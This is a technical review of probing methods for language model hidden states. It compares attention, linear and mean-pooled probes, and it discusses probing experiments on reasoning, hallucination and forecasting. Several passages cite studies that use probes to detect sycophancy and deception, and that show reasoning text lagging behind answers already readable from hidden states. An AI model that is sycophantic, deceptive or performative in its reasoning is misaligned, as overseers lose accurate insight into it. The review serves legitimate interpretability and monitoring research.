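The first part is the uncertainty that no probe can remove. $\epsilon_{\text{family}}$ is the extra loss of the best probe in the family, $\epsilon_{\text{training}}$ is how much worse the trained probe is than the best one, and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is the error from using a finite test set. Enlarging the family never increases $\epsilon_{\text{family}}$, but it often increases $\epsilon_{\text{training}}$.

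For example, suppose the text fully determines a balanced yes-or-no label and the test set is very large. A linear probe with a family error of 0.40 bits and a training error of 0.05 extracts 0.55 bits. An attention probe with a family error of 0.25 and a training error of 0.30 extracts 0.45. If more data cuts the training error to 0.01 for the linear probe and 0.05 for the attention probe, the linear probe extracts 0.59 bits and the attention probe 0.70. The attention probe now extracts more, although the hidden states and both probe families are unchanged.

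Xu and colleagues also bound the gap between the true extractable information and its estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ from $N$ examples. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples, and $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities. The bound shows why a richer family needs more data, but it is too loose to settle most comparisons. With 1,000 examples, $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about 0.77 bits, while a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit.

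In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues probed BERT, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared its hidden states with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. If a hidden state identifies its word, it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as the word's fixed vector does. Yet in Turkish, the best of 50 probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. BERT's hidden states appeared to contain less information than the fastText vectors in six of the eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to finite training data.

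### Why an unlimited probe cannot tell representations apart

A probe's average loss can't be lower than $H(Y \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between $R$ and $Y$. Pimentel and colleagues concluded in 2020 that researchers who want to measure the information in a representation should always use the best-scoring probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. But they also showed that researchers can't learn anything about the model from this mutual information.

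Their argument assumes that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. Some function, however complicated, then maps the hidden states $R$ back to the sentence $S$. The model computes $R$ from $S$, so by the data-processing inequality $R$ can't contain more information about the label than $S$ does. The inverse function computes $S$ from $R$, so $S$ can't contain more than $R$ either. Therefore

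$$I(R;Y) = I(S;Y)$$

The same holds for any layer of any model, trained or untrained, that meets the assumption. A perfect probe for parts of speech would measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of the language. It would give the same result for BERT as for any other model that keeps sentences distinct.

There is now good evidence that current models meet the assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard causal transformers with random initialisation, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, and that gradient descent preserves this. The researchers also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but they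 also found no identical states in models with weights rounded to four or eight bits.

If the last token's hidden state identifies the whole text, it has as much mutual information with the label as all the hidden states together, so an attention probe can't beat a last-token probe by finding information that the last token lacks. When researchers say that a signal is at a particular token, or that a later layer contains more of it, they can only mean that the signal is easier to extract there.

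Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's hidden states. They worked through the text one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduced the hidden state at that position. This took 28 seconds per prompt on average and required the hidden states at every position. They left efficient recovery from the last position's hidden state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that the problem has only one correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

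Intervention methods, which change hidden states to test what a model uses, face a related problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used complex nonlinear maps to match an algorithm for a pronoun-like naming task to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy. They say the earlier debate over probe complexity was never resolved.

### Four principles for choosing a probe

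If an unlimited probe is uninformative, researchers need a reason to choose one limit over another. Pimentel and colleagues sorted the existing answers into three principles in 2022 and added their own, the architectural bottleneck principle:

| Principle | What probing should measure | Recommended probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | What the model's final layer could separate | A linear probe |
| Maximum information | How much information the hidden states contain | The best-scoring probe, however complex |
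| Easy extraction | How easy the information is to extract | The simplest probe that performs well |
| Architectural bottleneck | How much a component of the model could extract | A probe with the same architecture as that component |

The linearity principle fits the final layer, which applies a linear projection and a softmax, but there is no obvious reason for earlier layers to make information linearly separable. The easy-extraction principle fits what most researchers seem to want from probing, but there is no agreed measure of ease. The number of layers is a poor measure, for instance, because a wide enough MLP with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function.

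Under the architectural bottleneck principle, a probe should have the same architecture as the model component that would use the information. The probe for the final layer is therefore linear, which makes the linearity principle a special case, and the probe for an attention head is itself an attention head. Such a probe can still learn the task itself, a risk that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises for expressive probes in general. But matching the architecture makes the question more specific, because a head trained inside the model could in principle have learned the same thing.

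### The pairwise attention probe

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to syntax. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence, except one root word, to the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", for example, "greed" and "love" both depend on "blind". Pimentel and colleagues asked how much of the tree an attention head could recover through its attention weights, because attention heads are the only components of a transformer that combine several tokens. To find out, they used a pairwise attention probe, which they call the attentional probe.

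It multiplies each word's hidden state $r_i$ by a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$, as a transformer head does, and takes dot products to get a score for every ordered pair of words. A softmax turns these scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

An extra all-zero vector represents the root, so the probe can also score each word as the possible top of the tree. The matrices start with random values and are trained while the model stays frozen. Each has 64 rows, the same number as in the model's own attention heads. With hidden states of width 768, the two matrices have 98,304 parameters in total.

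The probe then multiplies the weights of all the links in a tree $t$ and divides by the total for all possible trees:

$$q(t \mid R) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in t} w_{ij}}{\sum_{t'}\prod_{(i,j)\in t'} w_{ij}}$$

A two-word sentence has two possible trees, depending on which word is the root. If both links in one tree have a weight of 0.6 and both links in the other have a weight of 0.3, the products are 0.36 and 0.09, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first tree is correct, the loss is $-\log_2 0.8$, or 0.32 bits.

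A sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-1}$ possible trees. For 15 words, the average sentence length in the English data, that is about $3 \times 10^{16}$, too many to add up one by one. The matrix-tree theorem gives the sum as the determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix built from the weights. For the two-word sentence, the determinant is 0.45, the sum of 0.36 and 0.09. A computer can calculate the $15 \times 15$ determinant for a 15-word sentence almost instantly, so the probe can be trained on the probability of the whole tree.

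This probe has no value vector, and its prediction is the attention weights. A single-query attention probe instead uses its weights to combine the tokens' scores for a label.

### What the experiment found

The experiment used three models from 2018 and 2019. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree and measured how much of this the probe extracted at each layer:

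| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

They also trained a symmetric version with $K = Q$, modelled on earlier probes for syntax. It gives a pair of words the same score in either order, which makes it harder to tell which word depends on the other. The best symmetric probe extracted 23 bits, 5 fewer than the pairwise probe. Each bit roughly doubles the typical probability that a probe gives to the correct tree, so the pairwise probe's is about 32 times as high. Earlier researchers had made their probes simpler than the component they wanted to understand, and so underestimated what that component could do.

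The pairwise probe could not extract most of the tree from an untrained model with BERT's architecture. By the maximum-information argument, the untrained model's hidden states should contain just as much information about the tree as the trained model's, so an unlimited probe would miss the difference between them. The limited probe detected it because training had made the syntax accessible to an attention head. Untrained models are also a useful general control for probes.

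The percentages are approximate. The 31.2 bits are an estimate from the best of 50 larger neural parsers. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the starting uncertainty, before a probe is given the sentence, by retraining each type of probe on word positions alone. The starting uncertainty therefore isn't exactly the same for every type of probe, which affects both the 90% and the 5-bit gap.

### What a component could extract and what it does extract

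Pimentel and colleagues also put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the tree formula, without any training. No head's weights closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads might each track some of the links, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of this. The probe results show that a head could compute most of the tree, but Pimentel and colleagues say that whether BERT uses this information remains an open question.

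The amount of information an attention head could extract is an upper bound on the amount it does extract. A layer may extract more than any one of its heads could, because it has several heads followed by a feed-forward block. Even for one head, the measured value may be too low to be an upper bound, because training doesn't always find the best $K$ and $Q$.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent example of information that is available but not used. In a task with about 50 candidate answers, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had output a wrong one. The paper's rough conversion of accuracy into information gives at least 0.65 bits for the model's own answers and about 3.3 bits for the probe. The paper treats the second figure as illustrative because the two come from different sets of trials.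 The final layer is linear, so a linear probe matches it, and the architectural bottleneck principle correctly implies that the model could have read the answer but doesn't explain why it failed to.

### Does the principle justify a single-query attention probe?

A transformer head at the last position $n$ computes its query from that token's hidden state. Combining its query and key matrices, its weight on token $j$ is proportional to

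$$\exp\left(u(x_n)^\top x_j\right), \qquad u(x_n) = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q\, x_n}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the head's query. In a single-query attention probe, a fixed vector $q$ takes the place of $u(x_n)$, so the probe looks for the same thing in every text. A real head can look for something different depending on the last token and the context it carries.

The single-query probe is therefore a restricted version of a head. A head could approximate it if the last token's hidden state had a component that was the same in every text, which is plausible when all prompts end with the same formatting marker. The match would not be exact because models such as Llama normalise hidden states before the attention block and make the scores depend on the distance between tokens. Still, a head at that layer could probably extract the same information as a successful single-query probe,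 and it might succeed where the probe fails, just as the pairwise probe extracted more than the symmetric one.

Applying the principle strictly would mean using a probe whose query depends on the text. On today's text-generating models, the pairwise probe would also need a mask to prevent words from attending to later ones, because the attention heads in those models, unlike BERT's, can't attend to later words.

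The principle is less helpful for choosing between probe designs because it doesn't specify how large a component should be. An attention probe with an MLP in front, like the one Kramár and colleagues used, resembles a feed-forward block followed by a head in the next layer. One could keep adding layers until the probe was as large as the rest of the model. Pimentel and colleagues warn that the measure may then become meaningless, since training error would outweigh the limits of the architecture.

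Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a different criterion, that the choice of probe family shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent coordinate systems a model happens to use. They prove that, under certain conditions, the final hidden states of two models that always produce the same outputs differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. If the probe family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space of functions, the only options are polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. On a task about agreement between tokens, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC.

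A single-query attention probe meets the first of these requirements but not the second. If the coordinates change, new query and value vectors can compensate exactly. Any constant this change adds to the query scores cancels in the softmax, and any constant it adds to the votes goes into the bias. But the sum of two single-query probes with different queries is generally a two-head probe, so the family isn't a linear space, and by this criterion attention probes are not among the simplest probes.

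The type of probe can greatly affect how much information it extracts. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained attention and linear probes to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would eventually give to multiple-choice questions. The best attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and the best linear probe 31.85%. If the four answers are equally common, the attention probe's predictions must carry at least 1.28 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer, compared with at least 0.02 bits for the linear probe's. The architectural bottleneck principle suggests that an attention head could probably collect much of this information from the hidden states. But the principle can't be used to tell whether the model had already worked out the answer or the probe inferred it from the reasoning so far, since an attention head could either retrieve an existing answer or infer one.

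## Where attention probes recover more: signals that move between tokens

*Reasoning Theater* tested how well probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from part of its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The attention probe scored 87.98% and the linear probe 31.85%. The two probes had access to different numbers of tokens, which affects how to interpret the gap.

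### Predicting an answer before the model gives it

The researchers used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The label was the letter the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

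For each layer, they trained one attention probe of the kind Kantamneni and colleagues had published. Each training example was a random prefix of a response, so the probe had to predict the model's final answer letter from the hidden states up to an arbitrary token. If it had seen only complete responses, it could have learned to rely on the closing lines, where the model states its answer. At test time, the researchers ran the probe on every prefix of the held-out responses to get a running probability for each letter.

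The overall accuracy of 87.98% is an average over all positions for each question, then over questions. Even if the probe was always right in the second half of the positions, it must have averaged about 76% in the first half, so it was often right long before the end.

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer. In forced answering, they cut off the reasoning at some point, inserted text that ends it and begins the answer, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. For the text monitor, they gave the reasoning so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the reasoning was heading towards. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear direction.

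On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor's accuracy started much lower and caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved at similar rates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the response and averaged the difference in slope between the probe and the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its answer can already be predicted from its hidden states.

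The early gap between probe and monitor shows that the text had not yet revealed the answer, but not that the model had already chosen one. On an easy question, anyone who knows the right answer can often predict the model's answer too. The monitor was not allowed to make such predictions, while the probe had trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. Forced answering doesn't show that the model had already chosen either, because the model may work out the answer in the extra computation it performs when asked for one.

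Some evidence suggests that the probe's confidence reflects real uncertainty. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux. These responses contained 0.020 moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But within a response, such moments didn't consistently coincide with changes in the probe's confidence.

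The probes did worse on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scoring 55.38% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 73.41% on the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that smaller models recall fewer answers immediately and have to work out more of them. However, many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed, possibly because probe training was unstable, so the probes may account for part of the difference.

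### What the 56-point gap measures

The linear probe in this comparison read one hidden state at a time. The researchers' summary of *Reasoning Theater* calls the linear probes "single-token". At the 400th token, the linear probe could use one hidden state, while the attention probe could use 400.

The comparison therefore changes both the number of tokens the probe can read and whether it learns how to weight them. A mean-pooled linear probe would have separated these effects, but the comparison table doesn't include one. The gap measures the combined value of reading many tokens and learning their weights. It isn't evidence that linear decoding fails, since the attention probe's token scores are linear too.

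A simple example shows how little 31.85% says about linear decoding. Suppose a linear probe can read the answer perfectly at 9% of tokens and not at all at the others, where it is right 25% of the time by chance. Its average accuracy is then

$$0.09 \times 100\% + 0.91 \times 25\% \approx 31.8\%$$

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. An attention probe that gave nearly all its weight to the informative tokens would be right on every prefix that contained at least one of them.

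Mean pooling might do just as well in this example. If the uninformative tokens add the same amount to every letter's score, averaging shrinks the differences between the four scores but doesn't change which is highest. Learned weights matter when the other tokens add noise, or when earlier tokens point to an answer that the model later abandons. *Reasoning Theater* describes a case of such a change in a response to a question about Python. The probe favoured option B, with about 90% confidence after the model had considered each option, until step 38, when the model noticed that the question concerned Python 3 and switched to C. A plain average would still have included the earlier tokens that favoured B.

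The training settings also favoured the attention probe. The researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay in a sweep over attention probes, whose accuracy ranged from about 25% to 88%, then reused those settings for the linear probe. The linear probe may not have reached its minimum loss in 20 epochs at a learning rate chosen for another probe, even though fitting it is a convex problem.

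Linear probes on a single token can predict a model's answer when the token is well chosen. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning and concluded that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It takes the hidden states at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", subtracts the average for "no" from the average for "yes", and scores new examples by how closely their hidden states align with the resulting direction. This probe uses the same token in every prompt, whereas the linear probe in *Reasoning Theater* had to use one set of weights at every position in a long response.

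### How quickly a readable answer can disappear

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how the readability of an answer changes from one token to the next. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, synthetic reasoning problems with several candidate answers. A small probe compared one last-layer hidden state with the model's representation of each candidate. They then lined up the responses by the point at which the model's conclusion first named the final answer:

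| Position relative to the final answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

Chance was about 18%. A single-token probe applied at a random position in these responses would usually fail to read the answer, but an attention probe could in principle learn to find the tokens where the answer is readable.

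These peaks may have little to do with a decision, since the hidden state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to produce that name. Han and colleagues tested this at tokens where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet mentioned the right one. One probe predicted the next name with 96.6% accuracy, while another probe trained on the same hidden states to predict the final answer reached only 22.1%. An attention probe that attends to such tokens might therefore be detecting whichever candidate the model is about to name.

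Han and colleagues then used the attention probe from *Reasoning Theater* on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and got a different result. They trained it on MMLU-Redux and tested it on 467 other MMLU questions, at positions where the next option the response mentioned differed from its final answer. At layer 22, the probe predicted the final answer with an accuracy 62.8 percentage points higher than always choosing the most common letter. Even before the response had mentioned any option letter, the advantage was 40.2 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%.

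That last result makes it unlikely that the probe solved the questions itself, since it would then have predicted the correct answer more often. But the 79.8% includes late positions, where the text may already have revealed the model's choice. The task, model, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't say why the final answer was so much easier to read in the second.

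Han and colleagues also tried an attention probe that read only a 64-token window, on the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. At the end it reached 91.5%. The corresponding probe in *Reasoning Theater*, which read everything up to the current token, averaged 64.46% over all positions on the same model. The comparison suggests, but only tentatively, that tokens further back contributed a lot. Han and colleagues had just 670 usable responses, and they excluded this experiment from their main conclusions after one of its controls failed.

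These results fit the usual case for learned pooling, in which only a few tokens are informative and their positions vary. The hidden states of those tokens must also have something in common that a fixed query vector can match.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect combinations of colour and shape in three models. Mean-pooled probes reached 88.3%, 73.2% and 88.8% accuracy on test images, and were less accurate than probes with attention pooling on the training task. But the probe that classifies best doesn't necessarily learn the best direction for controlling the model. When the researchers added the learned directions to the hidden states to change the models' outputs, the mean-pooled directions worked better than those from attention probes without extra regularisation.

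### Transfer and early stopping

*Reasoning Theater* also tested the MMLU-trained probes on GPQA-Diamond without further training. They predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer 67.77% of the time and GPT-OSS's 50.74%, compared with 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning on 19 GPQA questions changed these figures by less than a quarter of a point. The probes can't have got these results by memorising the subject matter of the MMLU questions, but they may have learned a rule that works for any lettered question, such as detecting tokens where the reasoning favours one of the letters. The figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on GPQA. For DeepSeek-R1 this was layer 39, whereas layer 32 did best on MMLU-Redux.

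A probe is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 probe was well calibrated on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. The GPT-OSS probe was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

Good calibration makes it possible to stop the reasoning early. Once the probe's confidence in one letter passes a threshold, the system stops generating and returns that letter. In the table below, accuracy is a percentage of what the model achieved with its full reasoning, and the DeepSeek-R1 figures use a threshold of 95%:

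| Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The apparent improvement on GPQA-Diamond is about one question in a test set of 157. Lowering the threshold to 80% for DeepSeek-R1 on that benchmark saved 50% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. This use only requires the probe to predict the right letter, whether it reads an answer the model has already reached or computes one from the reasoning so far.

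### Predicting hallucinations from the prompt

Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared attention and linear probes that could both read the whole prompt. The probes predict, before a model generates anything, whether it will hallucinate, meaning give a fluent but wrong answer. The researchers tested five models with up to about 9 billion parameters on three sets of short-answer questions. They labeled each question by whether the model got it wrong when always choosing the most likely next token. The linear probe read the mean hidden state over all prompt tokens, whereas the one in *Reasoning Theater* read only a single hidden state.

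| Dataset | Linear probe, average AUROC | Attention probe, average AUROC | Range of differences across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | +0.079 to +0.183 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | +0.042 to +0.151 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | −0.025 to +0.160 |

The attention probe did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It significantly outperformed the linear probe in a test on the rankings, although the 15 combinations share models and datasets and so aren't independent. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's explanation is that the learned query picks out the parts of the prompt that indicate a risk of error, while an equal average obscures them. In SQuAD, for example, the question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the relevant sentence can be anywhere in it.

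The smaller average gain on HotpotQA fits this explanation. Its questions require combining facts from several places, so a small group of tokens may not be enough. But Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.160 on HotpotQA, slightly more than on SQuAD, so the spread of the evidence can't be the only factor affecting the gain.

The choice of layer may account for some of the advantage. The linear baseline used the last layer, but Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that intermediate layers were among the most informative for attention probes. Comparing the attention probe with a mean-pooled probe on the same layer would isolate the effect of pooling.

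Their results don't support their further claim that the advantage disappears when the model's answer is a single token, as with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the attention probe beat the linear probe on all four models, by 0.020 to 0.224 AUROC. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, it beat the linear probe by 0.052 on one model, but on the other it scored exactly 0.500 while the linear probe scored 0.639. A probe that gives every example the same output has an AUROC of 0.500, so that attention probe probably failed to train.

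Miftakhova and Zaytsev improved the attention probe further by changing its labels. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong. On SQuAD, this raised the probe's AUROC for Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, from 0.732 to 0.780. They didn't train the linear probe on these labels, so the comparison above uses only the scores from ordinary yes-or-no labels.

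### Forecasting models, where the simple average keeps up

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared probes with mean, attention and covariance pooling on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. The probes predicted whether the model's forecast would turn out to be correct. The researchers trained each type of probe at all 36 layers and at seven stopping points from the start to the end of the reasoning, and tested them on 302 questions with ten responses each.

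The attention probes ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones about as well as the covariance probes did, but they were consistently overconfident. The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21, which had an error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The probe's advantage was in calibration, since the two had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76.

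No type of probe was consistently best on two other models, whose weights the researchers also left unchanged. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.054, while the best covariance probe reached an AUROC of 0.790. On GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102, but a linear probe had the lowest calibration error at 0.097. These calibration errors are all well below those of the models' stated confidence, which were 0.287 and 0.255.

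The attention probes in *Reasoning Theater* were mostly well calibrated, so attention pooling doesn't inherently cause overconfidence. Overconfidence may depend on the label or the training data. Rescaling the forecasting probes' raw probabilities could also reduce the calibration error without changing the AUROC.

Learned pooling may add little here partly because whether a forecast is correct depends heavily on the question. Probes that read only up to the end of the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only 26 to 33% when they didn't. Many later hidden states may reflect how well the articles support an answer, in which case averaging them would preserve the signal.

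An attention probe still helped track changes in individual forecasts. The researchers removed one article from a prompt or added a misleading one, then compared the change in the forecast probability with the change in the output of a layer-20 attention probe. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. They also did so in 78.5% of the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast substantially but left the written reasoning unchanged. But the probe also reads the prompt, so its output may reflect the articles themselves as well as the model's use of them.

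For mathematics problems, the same researchers used probes on a single token, the last one before the model writes its final answer in a box. The probes predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.894 for Qwen3-8B and 0.929 for a version trained to state its confidence more accurately. The best alternative, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, reached 0.752 and 0.865. Because the box marks the same point in every response, the probe didn't have to learn which token to use.

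## Why attention probes often only match linear probes

An attention probe with a position bias can reproduce mean pooling exactly and can come arbitrarily close to reading only the last token, so the best possible attention probe does at least as well as either method. In practice, trained attention probes often only match the simpler probes and sometimes do worse.

An attention probe may only match a linear probe because the linear probe's fixed pooling rule already selects the right tokens, so learned weights add nothing. Training may also have failed to find a good query, or found one that fits the training texts but not new ones. Comparing training and test losses helps to tell these cases apart. If the attention probe ends with a higher training loss than a mean-pooled linear probe, its training has failed. If its training loss is lower but its test loss is higher, it has overfitted.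 This check is only approximate with weight decay or early stopping, because both keep the training loss above its minimum.

### What the comparisons found

EleutherAI compared last-token, mean-pooled and attention probes on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers of each. It used two collections of datasets. One, from the earlier MOSAIC project, includes news articles, bank customers' questions, product reviews and computer code. The other comes from Neurons in a Haystack, a 2023 probing study by Gurnee and colleagues. EleutherAI kept only the datasets from that study with one label per text.

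| Comparison | MOSAIC datasets | Neurons in a Haystack datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean against last token | Mean generally better | Last token generally better |
| One-head attention against mean | Mixed | Attention better |
| Eight-head attention against mean | Attention mostly better | – |
| Eight-head attention against last token | – | No clear difference |

Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever fixed rule suits the dataset. It reports accuracy in scatter plots without significance tests, so small differences between probes may be noise.

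Kantamneni and colleagues had found a limited benefit from attention probes earlier in 2025. Sparse-autoencoder probes beat the baselines less often once those included a one-head attention probe, but the baselines could still use the last token instead. This implies that attention beat the last token on some datasets, but not necessarily on average. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, attention, softmax and mean pooling all came near the top.

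### When a fixed rule already looks in the right place

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares last-token, mean-pooled and attention probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same pipeline for each. To detect high-stakes conversations, the researchers trained the probes on synthetic single messages and tested them on real multi-turn conversations. The mean-pooled logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the last-token probes about 0.69.

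For sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim instead of correcting it, the ranking of the fixed pooling rules reversed. The replies followed a template, and sycophantic and candid ones differed mainly in their last few words. On held-out replies, the last-token logistic regression probe scored 0.975, the attention probe scored 0.974, and the mean-pooled probes scored lowest. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

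The attention probe came close to the better fixed rule both times, even though that rule was the mean in one case and the last token in the other. An attention probe would therefore help someone who doesn't know which tokens contain the evidence, but would add little for someone who has already tried both fixed rules and kept the better one.

Easy test data can also hide a difference between the two kinds of probe. On held-out messages similar to the training data, the mean-pooled high-stakes probe already scored 0.993, so the attention probe, at 0.996, had little room to do better. For deception, the probes read a median of only six tokens per training example, which gives an attention probe few tokens to choose from. Three of the five deception probes also scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out data similar to their training data.

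Researchers sometimes remove uninformative tokens by hand, which narrows the gap between attention probes and mean-pooled probes. In the high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens in a training example were formatting markers, identical in both classes. The researchers excluded them because they diluted the pooled signal. An attention probe could have learned to give these tokens little weight, but a mean-pooled probe cannot ignore them, so removing them helps the mean-pooled probe more.

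### Training can miss the better query

The query and value vectors depend on each other during training. Writing $z_j = q^\top x_j$ for the query score of token $j$, the output $f$ of a one-head probe changes as follows:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j\left(v^\top x_j - f\right), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = \sum_{j}\alpha_j x_j$$

Raising a token's query score moves the probe's output towards that token's value score. The value vector starts with random entries, so the value scores are noise at first. If the informative token in a positive example happens to have a negative value score, training lowers its query score. The token then contributes less to the updates of the value vector, so its value score takes longer to correct. Whether the probe recovers depends on the random start and the training settings.

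The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can decide whether an attention probe works at all. For *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. The probe, the data, the batch size and the 20 epochs stayed the same. These are the accuracies at the best layer for predicting DeepSeek-R1's answer:

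| Learning rate | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.94% | 86.13% | 87.98% |
| 0.0001 | 76.19% | 79.15% | 79.48% |
| 0.00001 | 25.52% | 25.53% | 25.49% |

At the lowest learning rate, the probe did no better than guessing among four letters. Anyone who had tried only that rate would have concluded that the answer was not in the hidden states. The best result, 87.98%, came from the highest learning rate and the lowest weight decay, so an even better setting may lie outside the tested range. The percentages are test accuracies, so if the researchers used them to choose the setting, 87.98% is a slight overestimate.

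For the smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the researchers raised the learning rate to 0.005 and normalised the hidden states. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer's probe reached 71.81%, but the probes at the vast majority of layers failed. Unstable training is a plausible cause, because information readable at one layer is unlikely to disappear at the next and then return. If a study had probed only one layer, chosen in advance, its probe would probably have failed.

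EleutherAI's probes differed in optimisation as well as pooling. It trained the attention probes for 500 steps with AdamW, which scales each parameter's update using running averages of its recent gradients. It trained the last-token and mean-pooled probes for 2,000 steps with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss and works well on smooth convex problems such as fitting a linear probe.

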